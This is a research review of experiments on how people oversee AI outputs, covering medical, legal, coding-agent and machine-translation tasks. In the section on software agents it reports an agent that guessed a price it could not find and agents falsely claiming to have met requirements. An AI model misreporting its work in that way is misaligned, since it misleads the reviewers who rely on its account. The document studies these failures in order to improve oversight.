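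Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, set out when a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. They look at whether the person's first judgement, the AI's output and the final decision were each right. To be more accurate than the AI, the final decisions must correct more of its errors than they add, which is the condition from the previous section. To be more accurate than the person as well, they must also correct more of the person's first errors than they add. The accuracy of each alone doesn't determine whether a pair will meet both conditions.

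Their analysis of seven clinical case studies suggests that a pair can meet both conditions despite some automation bias, provided the person and the AI tend to err on different cases. But they also describe a "dominance trap", in which an AI much stronger than its users makes them less willing to correct it. A hospital that buys a better AI may therefore get better decisions than before while its doctors contribute less to them.

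People also make better decisions with an AI's help if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. *How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describes an experiment with several AIs that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. This was measured on a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Each additional 0.1 was associated with a gain of about 2 percentage points in the accuracy of participants' assisted decisions, relative to the better of the person and the AI alone. Because the AIs were equally accurate, the gain came from participants having a better guide to which answers to trust.

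Reviewers can also contribute information that the machine lacks. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists improved when they received contextual information that the AI did not have. A manager who knows that a late worker had a dentist's appointment has a similar advantage over the machine, unlike the participants who predicted maths scores.

A person and an AI may do better if each handles a different part of the task. In a benefit claim, for example, software could compare the income records while a person decides which record to believe. Only three experiments in the 2024 synthesis assigned separate parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could have been due to chance. The larger 2026 update found that dividing the work was associated with better results, compared with both people alone and whichever of the two did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that experiments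 with divided work may differ from the others in other ways, so the division may not be the cause.

### Stakes, fatigue, habit and error rates

Participants in these experiments had little to lose. The mammogram readings affected no patients. The Greek teachers earned 50 cents per survey for a charity, and the people predicting maths scores could win at most 15 Swiss francs on top of a small fee. Reviewers might check more carefully when somebody's health depends on the result. But they might also follow the machine more often when they have to justify every override to a manager, as the Polish employment advisers did. We can't tell from these experiments in which direction real stakes would change behaviour.

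The tasks were also short. The teachers reviewed one exercise, the recruiters and bankers made 12 choices, and the people predicting maths scores saw 20 profiles. A translator might review 200 letters in a day. Mental fatigue could lower the catch rate over that many cases without the reviewer noticing, but an experiment that ends after 20 cases is unlikely to detect this.

Habits take even longer to form. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions as an introduction to the supposed AI, but a radiologist who uses a real tool for a year sees thousands. Some users may stop checking, while others may learn which kinds of case the tool handles badly. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates don't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

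Recommendations in these experiments are also wrong far more often than those of most working systems. The supposed AI in the mammogram study was wrong in 30% of the test cases, the altered medical advice was wrong in half of the cases, and every score that the Greek teachers saw was wrong. Researchers do this because a realistic error rate would require thousands of cases to produce enough errors to study. The mix of cases can be unusual too. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used equal numbers of mammograms from women with and without cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that standard screening in Sweden detected cancer in about 5 of every 1,000 women.

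The prevalence effect may therefore lower reviewers' catch rate at work, where false corrections also reduce accuracy more. Suppose the very experienced radiologists kept the same two rates but worked with an AI that was wrong in only 5% of cases. They would be right in about 80% of cases, compared with 95% for the AI. In practice, they would probably learn to overrule such a reliable system less often, but an experiment in which 30% of the suggestions are wrong cannot show how far their two rates would then fall.

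## Experiments that change how the review is done

An organisation whose reviewers let too many errors through can ask for their judgement before showing them the machine's, give them better evidence, plant errors to keep them alert or bring in a second person. Researchers test these changes by giving people similar cases under two arrangements and comparing the results. Ideally the arrangements differ in only one respect, but in practice they often differ in several.

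### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may anchor on it. Asking for the reviewer's own answer first is one kind of *cognitive forcing*, which is any step that makes people think about a case before they can accept a recommendation.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) provided early support for the idea in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed photographs of meals to 199 people online, who had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some conditions, participants saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. In others, they had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, or had to wait 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

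When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who faced an obstacle. The obstacles also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people without AI found it 49% of the time, so the obstacles recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

Across all the meals, the obstacles made no clear difference. Participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with an obstacle and 56% without one. Always following the AI would have given 75%. The averages imply that, on meals where the AI was right, participants were correct about 67% of the time with an obstacle and 72% without one, so the false-correction rate rose along with the catch rate. These figures pool the three obstacles, so they don't show how much answering first contributed.

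Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the order of judgement separately in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Their 48 participants classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Over a third were final-year medical students, and the rest were practising doctors. Half the participants saw the AI's verdict before hearing each recording. The others classified the recording themselves, then saw the verdict and could change their answer.

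The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set its verdicts by hand to be correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something had broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, as the AI's accuracy also fell. Judging before seeing the AI's verdict didn't help overall. In the last block, people who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the verdict first. Every AI verdict in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so these percentages are also the rates at which participants caught the AI's errors.

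The doctors' first judgements, made without the AI, were about equally accurate in all four blocks, so the recordings had not become harder. From the second block on, their assisted judgements were less accurate than their first ones, which means some doctors had the right answer and gave it up. Their confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves when they kept disagreeing with the machine. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and when the researchers asked directly about changes, only 18 reported having noticed it.

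In an exploratory analysis, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also linked people's confidence in their answers to whether they kept them. The 27 people answered before seeing an AI's prediction. In the 206 cases where the two differed, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. Having people answer first may therefore do little to protect a correct answer they are unsure of, and it can make them less likely to correct a mistake they are confident in.

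The two larger experiments differ too much for their results to contradict each other. The meal study used members of the public and an AI with a constant error rate, while the heart-sound trial used medically trained people and an AI that broke down completely within 40 cases. The 13-point gap in the trial's last block may not carry over to ordinary faults, because few real tools fail like that and the mismatched pictures may have affected that block. Neither experiment found that cognitive forcing raised overall accuracy.

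Judging first is useful even if it doesn't improve decisions, because it records what the reviewer thought before seeing the machine's answer. Without that record, Schlicker and colleagues could not have shown that doctors were abandoning correct diagnoses. They also suggest that judging first may help doctors keep their skills, though it takes more time per case.

### Evidence that a reviewer can check

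Explanations meant to help reviewers see when a machine is wrong did not benefit them in two studies. In the meal study, the AI's errors came from failing to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. Its explanation then gave plausible figures for replacing some other ingredient, and few participants spotted the best clue to the error, which was an ingredient missing from the list. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the decisions of expert dermatologists and found that AI advice with an explanation was no better for them than the advice alone.

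Results for confidence scores are mixed. Some participants in the meal study also saw the AI's confidence level whenever it was low, but this made no significant difference to their performance across all the meals. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on estimating house prices in which a confidence score helped people adjust their trust in a model. That is a step towards fewer errors, but it doesn't show that people made better decisions.

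A citation gives the reviewer something to verify. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built around citations for the Superior Court of Los Angeles. A court can grant a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. Defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases, so the court is often the only one checking the creditor's paperwork. Staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, and the sampled files averaged 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% should have ended in a smaller award, and 32% needed amending before judgment was granted.

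Their assistant uses a language model to pick out relevant quotations and tables from the case file. Ordinary software then checks that each one appears in the file before the model assesses whether the case meets a given legal requirement. The reviewer sees the recommendation, a short explanation and links to the cited pages. Checking first keeps invented quotations out, though the model can still overlook or misread a page.

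The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. On average, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on each requirement and took 26% less time, saving about 13 seconds per requirement. The table shows four of the seven requirements.

| What the student had to check | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
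|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim was in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Whether the sum requested matched the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Students with the assistant were more accurate than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, which is unusual for a decision task in which the AI is better than the people. The margins over the AI were small and could be due to chance, but the students didn't reduce its accuracy. A likely reason is that checking a quoted date takes seconds, much less time than finding it in 55 pages. Most of the large time savings came on requirements that involved searching several pages for a fact.

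Part of the gain came from rejecting fewer sound claims. Students with the assistant caught 12 of the 19 address defects, one fewer than the unaided students, but raised far fewer false alarms about addresses. They caught 17 of the 18 sums that exceeded the complaint, while the unaided students caught 11. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly.

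The other students had no assistant, so the experiment measures the value of the whole tool and doesn't isolate the effect of the citations. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. This suggests that pointing readers to the relevant parts of a document may be more useful than giving them a summary.

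The law students were also newer to the work than court staff and had more time. The reference standard was the majority verdict of three trained law students, whose pairwise agreement on the date of last payment was 88%, so some of the "errors" on that requirement are open to dispute.

### Records of what a software agent did

A software agent carries out a task in many steps, such as browsing websites or editing files, and returns the result. A reviewer can check the result against a record of the steps. These records can be very long, and designers have tried to make them easier to use.

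*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a technology company. In the first, participants asked an agent that operates a web browser how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The agent's most common error, made six times, was to estimate the child's ticket price after failing to find it, and only three participants noticed.

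In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so these results are weak evidence for ranking the summaries. Participants who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart can give that impression while hiding a mistake inside one of the steps.

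In the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record and linked each item to the relevant screenshots and text. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts (of 48) | 35 | 37 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when the participant identified a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
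| Confidence when the participant accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display led to two more correct verdicts and saved some time, but with so few participants, these differences could be due to chance. Confidence also rose among people who had accepted a wrong answer. This harmful effect is the best supported, though the evidence for it is only slightly stronger.

The researchers wrote the checklists by hand, following the agent's account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think these ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The court assistant's recommendations could be wrong too, but the quotations beside them came from documents the AI had not written.

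Confidence was also a poor guide in *Looks Fine to Me*, a larger experiment by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026). Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks because of a fault in two, and had a defect that the checks didn't detect in the other two. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

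Participants readily identified the faults that made the checks fail, but they repaired only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Hardly any of them had skipped checking altogether. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got:

- In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the automatic checks.
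- In 40, they examined a risk connected with the task's requirements.
- In 35, their checking produced evidence of the defect.
- In 30, they recognised what the evidence meant.
- In 26, they then repaired the defect. (Participants repaired the other two by inspecting the code directly or through more general checking.)

One task asked for a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Someone has to think of that test, and asking the agent to "check the code" leaves that to the agent.

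Beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Repair rates also varied widely between defects, from 8% of participants on one task to 75% on another, so a single catch rate for "people overseeing coding agents" would mean little.

### Keeping reviewers alert

Planted weapon images could keep airport screeners alert because screeners see threats more often and learn at once when they miss one. But a similar remedy tested in the laboratory, frequent targets with feedback, also raised false alarms. An airport can check a false alarm by searching the bag, whereas a translator who becomes more suspicious may rewrite letters that were correct.

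The coding experiment offers some evidence on how long such an effect lasts, because a visible failure reminds people that the agent can be wrong. Participants repaired a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

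If the pattern held for a translator who learned of each planted error immediately, planting an error in every twentieth letter would produce an average catch rate of about 11% on the other letters, barely above the 9% that the translator would manage without reminders. Planting one in every fourth letter would raise the rate to about 23%, but a quarter of the translator's work would then be finding errors that the agency had planted. Before sending each letter, the agency would also have to remove any planted error that the translator had missed.

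Feedback may have a more lasting effect. After the first three coding tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had really worked. They repaired 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but when they did check, they recognised the defect more often. One participant said that failing a task that seemed easy had made them suspect a trap. But everyone received the feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement. Participants' confidence was high in both rounds.

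Planted errors can also give a misleading catch rate if they are easier to spot than the machine's own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a way to measure this, though without testing it on reviewers:

coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the machine's own errors / miss rate on independently planted errors

A ratio of 1 means the reviewer misses planted errors and the machine's own errors equally often. If a translator misses 20% of planted errors but 60% of the machine's own, the ratio is 3, and the agency's tests make the translator look much better at catching errors than they are. This could easily happen if the agency planted misspelt names while the software produced fluent mistranslations such as "The tenant must not paint the flat." To calculate the ratio, the agency needs letters in which someone has already found the machine's errors by careful checking.

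**Time limits and workload** are hard to assess because none of these experiments varied them separately. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on coding tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Repairing the defect must account for some of the difference, so forcing everyone to spend 11 minutes wouldn't necessarily help. In the court experiment, a four-minute limit might have increased the assistant's advantage in accuracy, because unaided students would have run out of time. It might also have hidden the time saved, because both groups would have worked up to the limit.

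The evidence on accountability is mostly self-reported. One participant in the coding study said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check a serious one more carefully. This is plausible, but participants in that study were often wrong about how well they had checked. Which decisions reviewers have to explain probably matters too. If they have to explain only their overrides, as the Polish employment advisers did, accepting is easier. It would be less easy if they might have to justify acceptances as well. A direct test would give reviewers the same cases and vary only which decisions they had to explain.

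### A second person

Berger and colleagues compared the usual arrangement, in which an AI advises one person, with one in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person breaks any tie. The researchers used ten existing datasets with over 41,000 judgements, on subjects from skin cancer and colonoscopy to fake videos and the risk of rearrest. They took answers that people had given without AI and calculated what every possible pair of people would have decided together with the AI.

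Separate judgement was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The gain came from how people settled disagreements in each arrangement. People who received advice adopted it only 34% of the time when it was correct and contradicted their own judgement, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the contradicting advice was wrong. Tiebreakers, who hadn't committed to an answer, sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. Because the AI was right in most disagreements, tiebreakers settled more of them correctly (about 62%) than people who received advice (about 52%).

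Always siding with the AI would also have settled about 62% correctly, so on these averages separate judgement roughly matched the AI working alone. The result varied between datasets. Separate judgement increased advised people's lead where they were already more accurate than the AI, but only narrowed the gap where they were less accurate.

Separate judgement also let more of the AI's errors through. Compared with advice, it made the final decision right about 12 percentage points less often when the AI was wrong and about 10 points more often when the AI was right. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses. Advice would be the better arrangement if letting through one of the AI's errors did more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a correct output. In medicine, though, the most harmful mistake is often a missed disease, whether the AI or the human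 misses it, and separate judgement identified more of the true positives in every dataset.

The choice of second person matters too. The least accurate third of people did 17 points better than with advice when a highly accurate person broke the ties, but about a point worse when the tiebreaker was weak. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors judge every case and senior doctors judge only the disagreements. The method fails when people can barely do the task. People spotted fake hotel reviews only 51% of the time, and in three comparisons on that task, advice with an explanation did better than separate judgement.

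This was a calculation from earlier experiments, and the tiebreakers did not know they were breaking ties. The comparison also changes two things, since separate judgement keeps the first person independent of the AI and adds another person. Comparing separate judgement with two people who both receive advice would show how much independence contributes. Independence is easy to lose in practice. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* notes that breast-screening programmes vary substantially in how they settle disagreements and what information the readers share. A second reader who sees the first reader's marks can anchor on them, just as a reviewer can anchor on a machine's answer.

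### The choices compared

The percentages in this table come from different tasks, so a larger number in one row doesn't make that choice better than another.

| Change to the review | Measured effect on errors | Cost in time | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's verdict (Schlicker and colleagues) | No overall gain; 52% right instead of 65% when the AI was always wrong | A second judgement on every case | Moderate: randomised and tests order alone, but small, with an artificial breakdown |
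| Answering first, waiting or clicking (Buçinca and colleagues) | People followed 48% of wrong suggestions instead of 64%; no clear change in overall accuracy | An extra answer, a 30-second wait or a click | Moderate: 199 members of the public, but three designs pooled |
| Adding explanations to advice (Berger and colleagues) | No gain among expert dermatologists | Extra reading, not measured | Limited: results differ between tasks |
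| Adding the AI's confidence to an explanation (Buçinca and colleagues) | No clear change in overall accuracy | Slight | Limited: one task |
| An assistant with citations, compared with no assistant (Worledge and colleagues) | Accuracy up 5.3 points | 26% less time per requirement | Good for the whole tool; doesn't isolate the citations |
| A checklist linked to an agent's record (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 37 correct verdicts instead of 35, of 48; more confidence in missed errors | 12 seconds less per answer, possibly by chance | Weak: 12 people |
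| A visible failure just beforehand (Dissanayake and colleagues) | People repaired 12 of 24 silent defects, compared with 1 of 11 after a correct task in between | Not measured | Weak: six people in the smaller group |
| Feedback on earlier results (Dissanayake and colleagues) | Repairs of silent defects rose from 28% to 51% | Not measured | Weak: no group without feedback |
| Planting errors to keep attention | More rare targets found in laboratory searches, with more false alarms | Time spent on planted errors | Indirect for most office work |
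| Different time limits, workloads or accountability | Not tested separately in these experiments | Unknown | None from these experiments |
| Separate judgement with a tiebreaker, compared with advice (Berger and colleagues) | Accuracy up about 4.5 points; more of the AI's errors got through | A second person in 22% to 49% of cases | Moderate: consistent across ten datasets, but calculated from earlier experiments |

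## Experiments on translators correcting machine drafts

A diagnosis is often simply right or wrong, but a translated page can contain many errors, some trivial and some serious. Researchers who study post-editing therefore score a text before and after someone edits it.

### How researchers score a translation

Several recent experiments use a method that Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Error Span Annotation*. A bilingual annotator marks each faulty passage in the translation as a minor error, such as bad grammar, or a major one, such as a changed meaning. A special tag covers anything the translation leaves out. The annotator then rates the text from 0 to 100 with the marks in view. One annotator gave 70 to a German version of "I've entered the burrata dimension" that translated "entered" with a verb meaning "put in". The translation of a sentence about transplanting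 vegetables got only 17 because it turned collards into cabbages and chard into lard.

Other methods calculate the score from the errors. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, give a minor error 1 penalty point, a major error 5 and a critical error 25. They then adjust for length:

quality score = 100 − 100 × (penalty points / words in the source text)

In their example, the machine translation of a 147-word text had 16 minor and 5 major errors, which gave it 41 penalty points and a score of about 72. A single critical error on top of these would have lowered the score to about 55.

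Scores depend heavily on who marks the errors. Kocmi and colleagues had two groups annotate the same translations with the same method, and one group marked 0.45 errors per segment while the other marked 1.00. With an older and more detailed method, the figures were 0.53 and 3.37. Comparing two versions of a text scored by the same annotators is therefore much safer than comparing scores from different experiments. They also note that ratings given without marking errors tend to reward fluency more than accuracy, which is a serious drawback if fluent sentences hide mistakes.

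Automatic scores can fail to reflect most of what an editor does. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, the scores given by human annotators rose by 16 to 26 points after editing, while scores from COMET, a widely used automatic measure, rose by less than one point on a larger set of the texts.

Annotators can also classify each edit. A post-editor may correct a machine error fully, correct it partly, replace it with another error or leave it alone. If the machine was right, an edit may improve the text, make no difference or introduce an error. The catch rates below count only full corrections, unless a study reports a looser measure.

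### Starting from a draft

A post-editor starts with a finished sentence and decides whether to keep it, rather than working out how to express the original. *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation* (Mihalache and Varela Salinas, 2026) notes that industry guidelines often tell post-editors not to improve wording that already conveys the meaning. This saves time and avoids new errors, but it gives the editor less reason to think about what the sentence should say.

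Some post-editors barely look at the original. *BlAInded by Fluency* (Scourneau and De Faria Pires, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Volkart and colleagues in which students left about half of the machine's errors uncorrected. Unless they had to read the source text first, the students mostly edited the translation on its own, even though they had the source text in front of them.

Post-editing, or correcting a machine draft, is usually faster than translating from scratch, which is why agencies use it. But most of the experiments below compare the edited text only with its machine draft, so they show how much editing improved the draft but not whether the same people would have made fewer errors if they had translated from scratch.

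### Students and fluent errors

Translators can catch a smaller share of the errors in a better machine translation and still produce a better final text. *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) repeated a 2014 experiment after Google had replaced its statistical translation system with a neural network. In both experiments, Japanese university students corrected Google's translation of the same Wikipedia passage about Steve Jobs.

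| | Statistical draft (43 students) | Neural draft (28 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Share corrected | 77.7% | 68% |
| Major errors left, on average | 6.9 | 3.2 |

The difference in correction rates could be due to chance. Yamada's explanation is still plausible, because the neural system's errors resembled the students' own. When the students translated another text from scratch, their most common error was distorting the meaning, as it was for the neural system. The statistical system produced more untranslated words and broken syntax, which are easy to see.

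One English sentence said that Gil Amelio, then head of Apple, "turned to" the company NeXT for an operating system. The neural draft said in natural Japanese that Amelio had moved to NeXT. Most students didn't notice this error, and the sentence containing it accounted for 38% of all the errors that remained after editing. Another sentence said that Jobs "was credited" as executive producer of *Toy Story*, but the draft said that he had joined as a member. Some students noticed that this was odd but didn't know enough English to correct it, and wrongly changed it to say that Jobs had invested money.

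Yamada's two drafts differed in many ways besides fluency. Scourneau and De Faria Pires came closer to isolating fluency by making two drafts with the same model, GPT-5. They asked it to translate a 594-word British newspaper editorial about the future of the European Union into French. One prompt just asked for a translation, and the other asked for varied vocabulary and natural French, without phrases copied from English. Two experienced translators agreed on a list of the errors in each draft.

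The researchers then randomly gave one of the drafts to each of 12 master's students, who had 110 minutes to edit it.

| | More literal draft | More idiomatic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 31 | 24 |
| Left untouched | 49.2% | 70.8% |
| Fully corrected | 30.6% | 15.2% |
| Faults in the edited text, on average | 27 | 22 |

The students with the idiomatic draft missed far more of its errors than those with the literal draft, and corrected only half as large a share. For example, the editorial described a war that "has horrified European populations". The literal draft kept "les populations européennes", but the idiomatic draft said that the war had deeply shocked "les opinions publiques", meaning public opinion. This is good French, but it omits that the public was European. Three of the six students did not restore the missing word. Nothing in the French looks wrong, so an editor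 can find the omission only by comparing it with the English.

The last row of the table gives a less gloomy picture of the idiomatic draft. It adds up the errors that students missed, repaired badly or introduced, and averages the counts of the two annotators. The texts edited from the idiomatic draft ended up with fewer faults, because that draft had fewer to begin with and its editors introduced fewer new ones. However, the annotators considered some of its errors more serious, so the final texts were not necessarily better. With either draft, editing lowered the number of faults only slightly. (The students also improved some passages that had no errors, which this count ignores.)

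Fluency may not be the only reason for the difference. Scourneau and De Faria Pires suggest that the idiomatic draft needed so few stylistic changes that editing it became monotonous and the students' attention drifted. The six students who received it may also have been less careful editors to begin with. The experiment, with 12 students and one editorial, is too small to separate these explanations, but its result fits Yamada's explanation.

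### Needless and harmful edits

Students who overlook errors in fluent text may also rewrite sentences that were fine. Mihalache and Varela Salinas asked 20 undergraduates to use ChatGPT-4.5 to translate a short German news item about inflation into Spanish, and then to correct the result in 45 minutes. They classified 132 instances in which the machine had made an error or a student had changed something correct:

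| What happened | Instances |
|---|---|
| Student corrected a machine error | 37 |
| Student left a machine error in place | 23 |
| Student replaced a machine error with another error | 7 |
| Student made a correct passage wrong | 28 |
| Student changed a correct passage to another correct wording | 37 |

The machine made 67 errors and the students corrected 37 of them, a catch rate of 55%. But 58 errors remained, because the students introduced 28 new ones. Only about a third of the 109 recorded changes fixed an error. When students changed a correct passage, they made it wrong 43% of the time. That figure covers only the correct passages they changed, whereas the false-correction rate would also count the ones they left alone.

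Students had particular trouble with verb tenses, correcting three of the machine's tense errors and leaving nine. A German past tense can correspond to either of two Spanish ones, and the right choice depends partly on when the event happened. A sentence with the wrong tense can still look fine on its own. Students also often changed specialist terms, sometimes replacing the correct term with a worse one.

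All 132 instances came from 12 of the students, and the other eight had none. The paper describes these eight as making only correct and necessary edits, but it should then have counted those edits as corrected errors, so it is unclear whether they edited well, received drafts with no errors or barely edited at all. The students' German was also only intermediate, so some may have misunderstood the original.

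Mihalache and Varela Salinas recommend that students check terms, tenses and meaning before polishing the style, and that teachers ask them to justify their edits. This might well reduce needless changes, but the experiment didn't test it.

### Knowledge of the subject

Knowing the subject can matter as much to a post-editor as knowing languages. Minder and colleagues had two groups edit French machine translations of research abstracts about language technology. One group was 16 researchers in that field. The other was four people with a background in translation or linguistics, including students and professors, so it was not a group of working professionals. The drafts came from three neural systems (DeepL, Systran and eTranslation), not large language models.

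For 24 drafts that both groups had edited, annotators compared the results:

| | Subject experts | Translators and linguists |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score (61.7 before editing) | 87.2 | 77.9 |
| Machine errors corrected | 72% | 54% |
| Machine errors left untouched | 19% | 37% |
| Correct passages made wrong | 33 | 26 |
| Errors in the edited texts | 131 | 190 |

The drafts had contained about 350 errors, and both groups improved them considerably. The subject experts changed more and introduced slightly more new errors, but they corrected far more errors than they introduced. They were especially good at replacing wrong technical terms. The translators and linguists conveyed the original meaning more faithfully, while the experts more often left out content or used overly literal wording.

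The researchers encouraged the experts to edit abstracts of their own publications, which gave them an advantage because they knew what the author had meant. A lawyer who edits a translation of someone else's contract has legal knowledge but not that advantage. One person in the translation group also left all the critical errors that remained in the edited texts, so the gap in quality scores partly reflects one bad edit.

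### Professionals and error highlights

Software can highlight likely errors in a translation. The highlights might help translators catch mistakes that read fluently, which are otherwise easy to miss. Two experiments tested them on professional translators, using drafts with planted errors.

In the newer experiment, van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter edits?*, asked eight professionals to correct Dutch translations of English news and biomedical texts. Each translator edited two texts of about 200 words in each of four conditions:

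- **No highlights.**
- **Predicted errors:** a model trained to find translation errors marked suspicious passages.
- **Differences from a corrected version:** a language model rewrote the translation, and the software marked whatever it had changed.
- **Differences with suggestions:** the software also offered the rewritten wording, which the translator could accept with a click.

The researchers planted two critical errors in each text, such as a reversed negation or a serious omission. Translators fixed 62.5% of these errors without highlights, about 91% with either kind of highlight, and about 84% with highlights plus suggestions.

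The paper's counts don't match these percentages. It reports that with highlights, translators fixed 125 of 128 planted errors, which would be 98%. But eight translators each editing two texts with two errors have only 32 chances to fix one. The percentages fit 20, 29, 29 and 27 out of 32, so they are probably right and the counts wrong. If so, highlights led to nine more corrections, and highlights with and without suggestions differ by only two.

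A more important limitation is that the highlighting software missed about a third of the planted errors. The researchers marked those by hand to test whether a mark helps translators see an error, but in ordinary use nobody would add the missing marks. If translators fix 91% of marked errors and 62.5% of unmarked ones, they would fix about 81% of all errors when using software that marks two-thirds of them. The figure could be lower if translators trust unmarked passages more than they otherwise would, as breast-screening readers seemed to do when an AI failed to mark a cancer.

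Highlights and suggestions did not clearly change overall quality or speed. The professionals improved the drafts a great deal with or without this help. Across all four conditions, one experienced translator's average ratings rose from 66 to 84 for the news texts and from 71 to 87 for the biomedical ones. Two planted errors are only a small part of a 200-word text, so a general quality rating can easily miss a difference in how many of them a translator fixes. That difference may matter more than the rest of the rating to a reader who depends on the missing "not".

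*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 42 professionals. Six translators first edited the texts to show which passages people tend to change. Another 24 did the main editing, and the remaining 12 assessed the results. The texts were biomedical abstracts and social media posts, which a neural system had translated from English into Italian or Dutch.

The researchers divided the 24 main editors into four groups, each with three translators per language. The first group saw no highlights. The second saw highlights on passages that at least two of the earlier translators had changed, the third on passages where the translation system was uncertain, and the fourth on passages marked by a model trained to find errors. The table shows how many of the 13 planted critical errors the editors edited, and how many major errors of any kind annotators found in a sample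 of the texts.

| | Planted errors edited | Major errors, Italian | Major errors, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine draft | – | 55 | 39 |
| No highlights | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Marks based on human edits | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| Marks based on the system's uncertainty | 60% | 42 | 18 |
| Marks from a trained model | 60% | 28 | 30 |

Sarti and colleagues found that translators with highlights edited 16 to 20 percentage points more of the planted errors. This agrees with the Dutch experiment, though the gain was smaller. The uncertainty-based highlights marked every planted error in both languages, but translators still left 40% of them unedited. The researchers had removed a negation from one sentence, which three of the six translators without highlights edited, compared with two of the six who saw it marked with an uncertainty-based highlight. A highlight does not show what is wrong, so a translator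 who has seen many false alarms may dismiss it.

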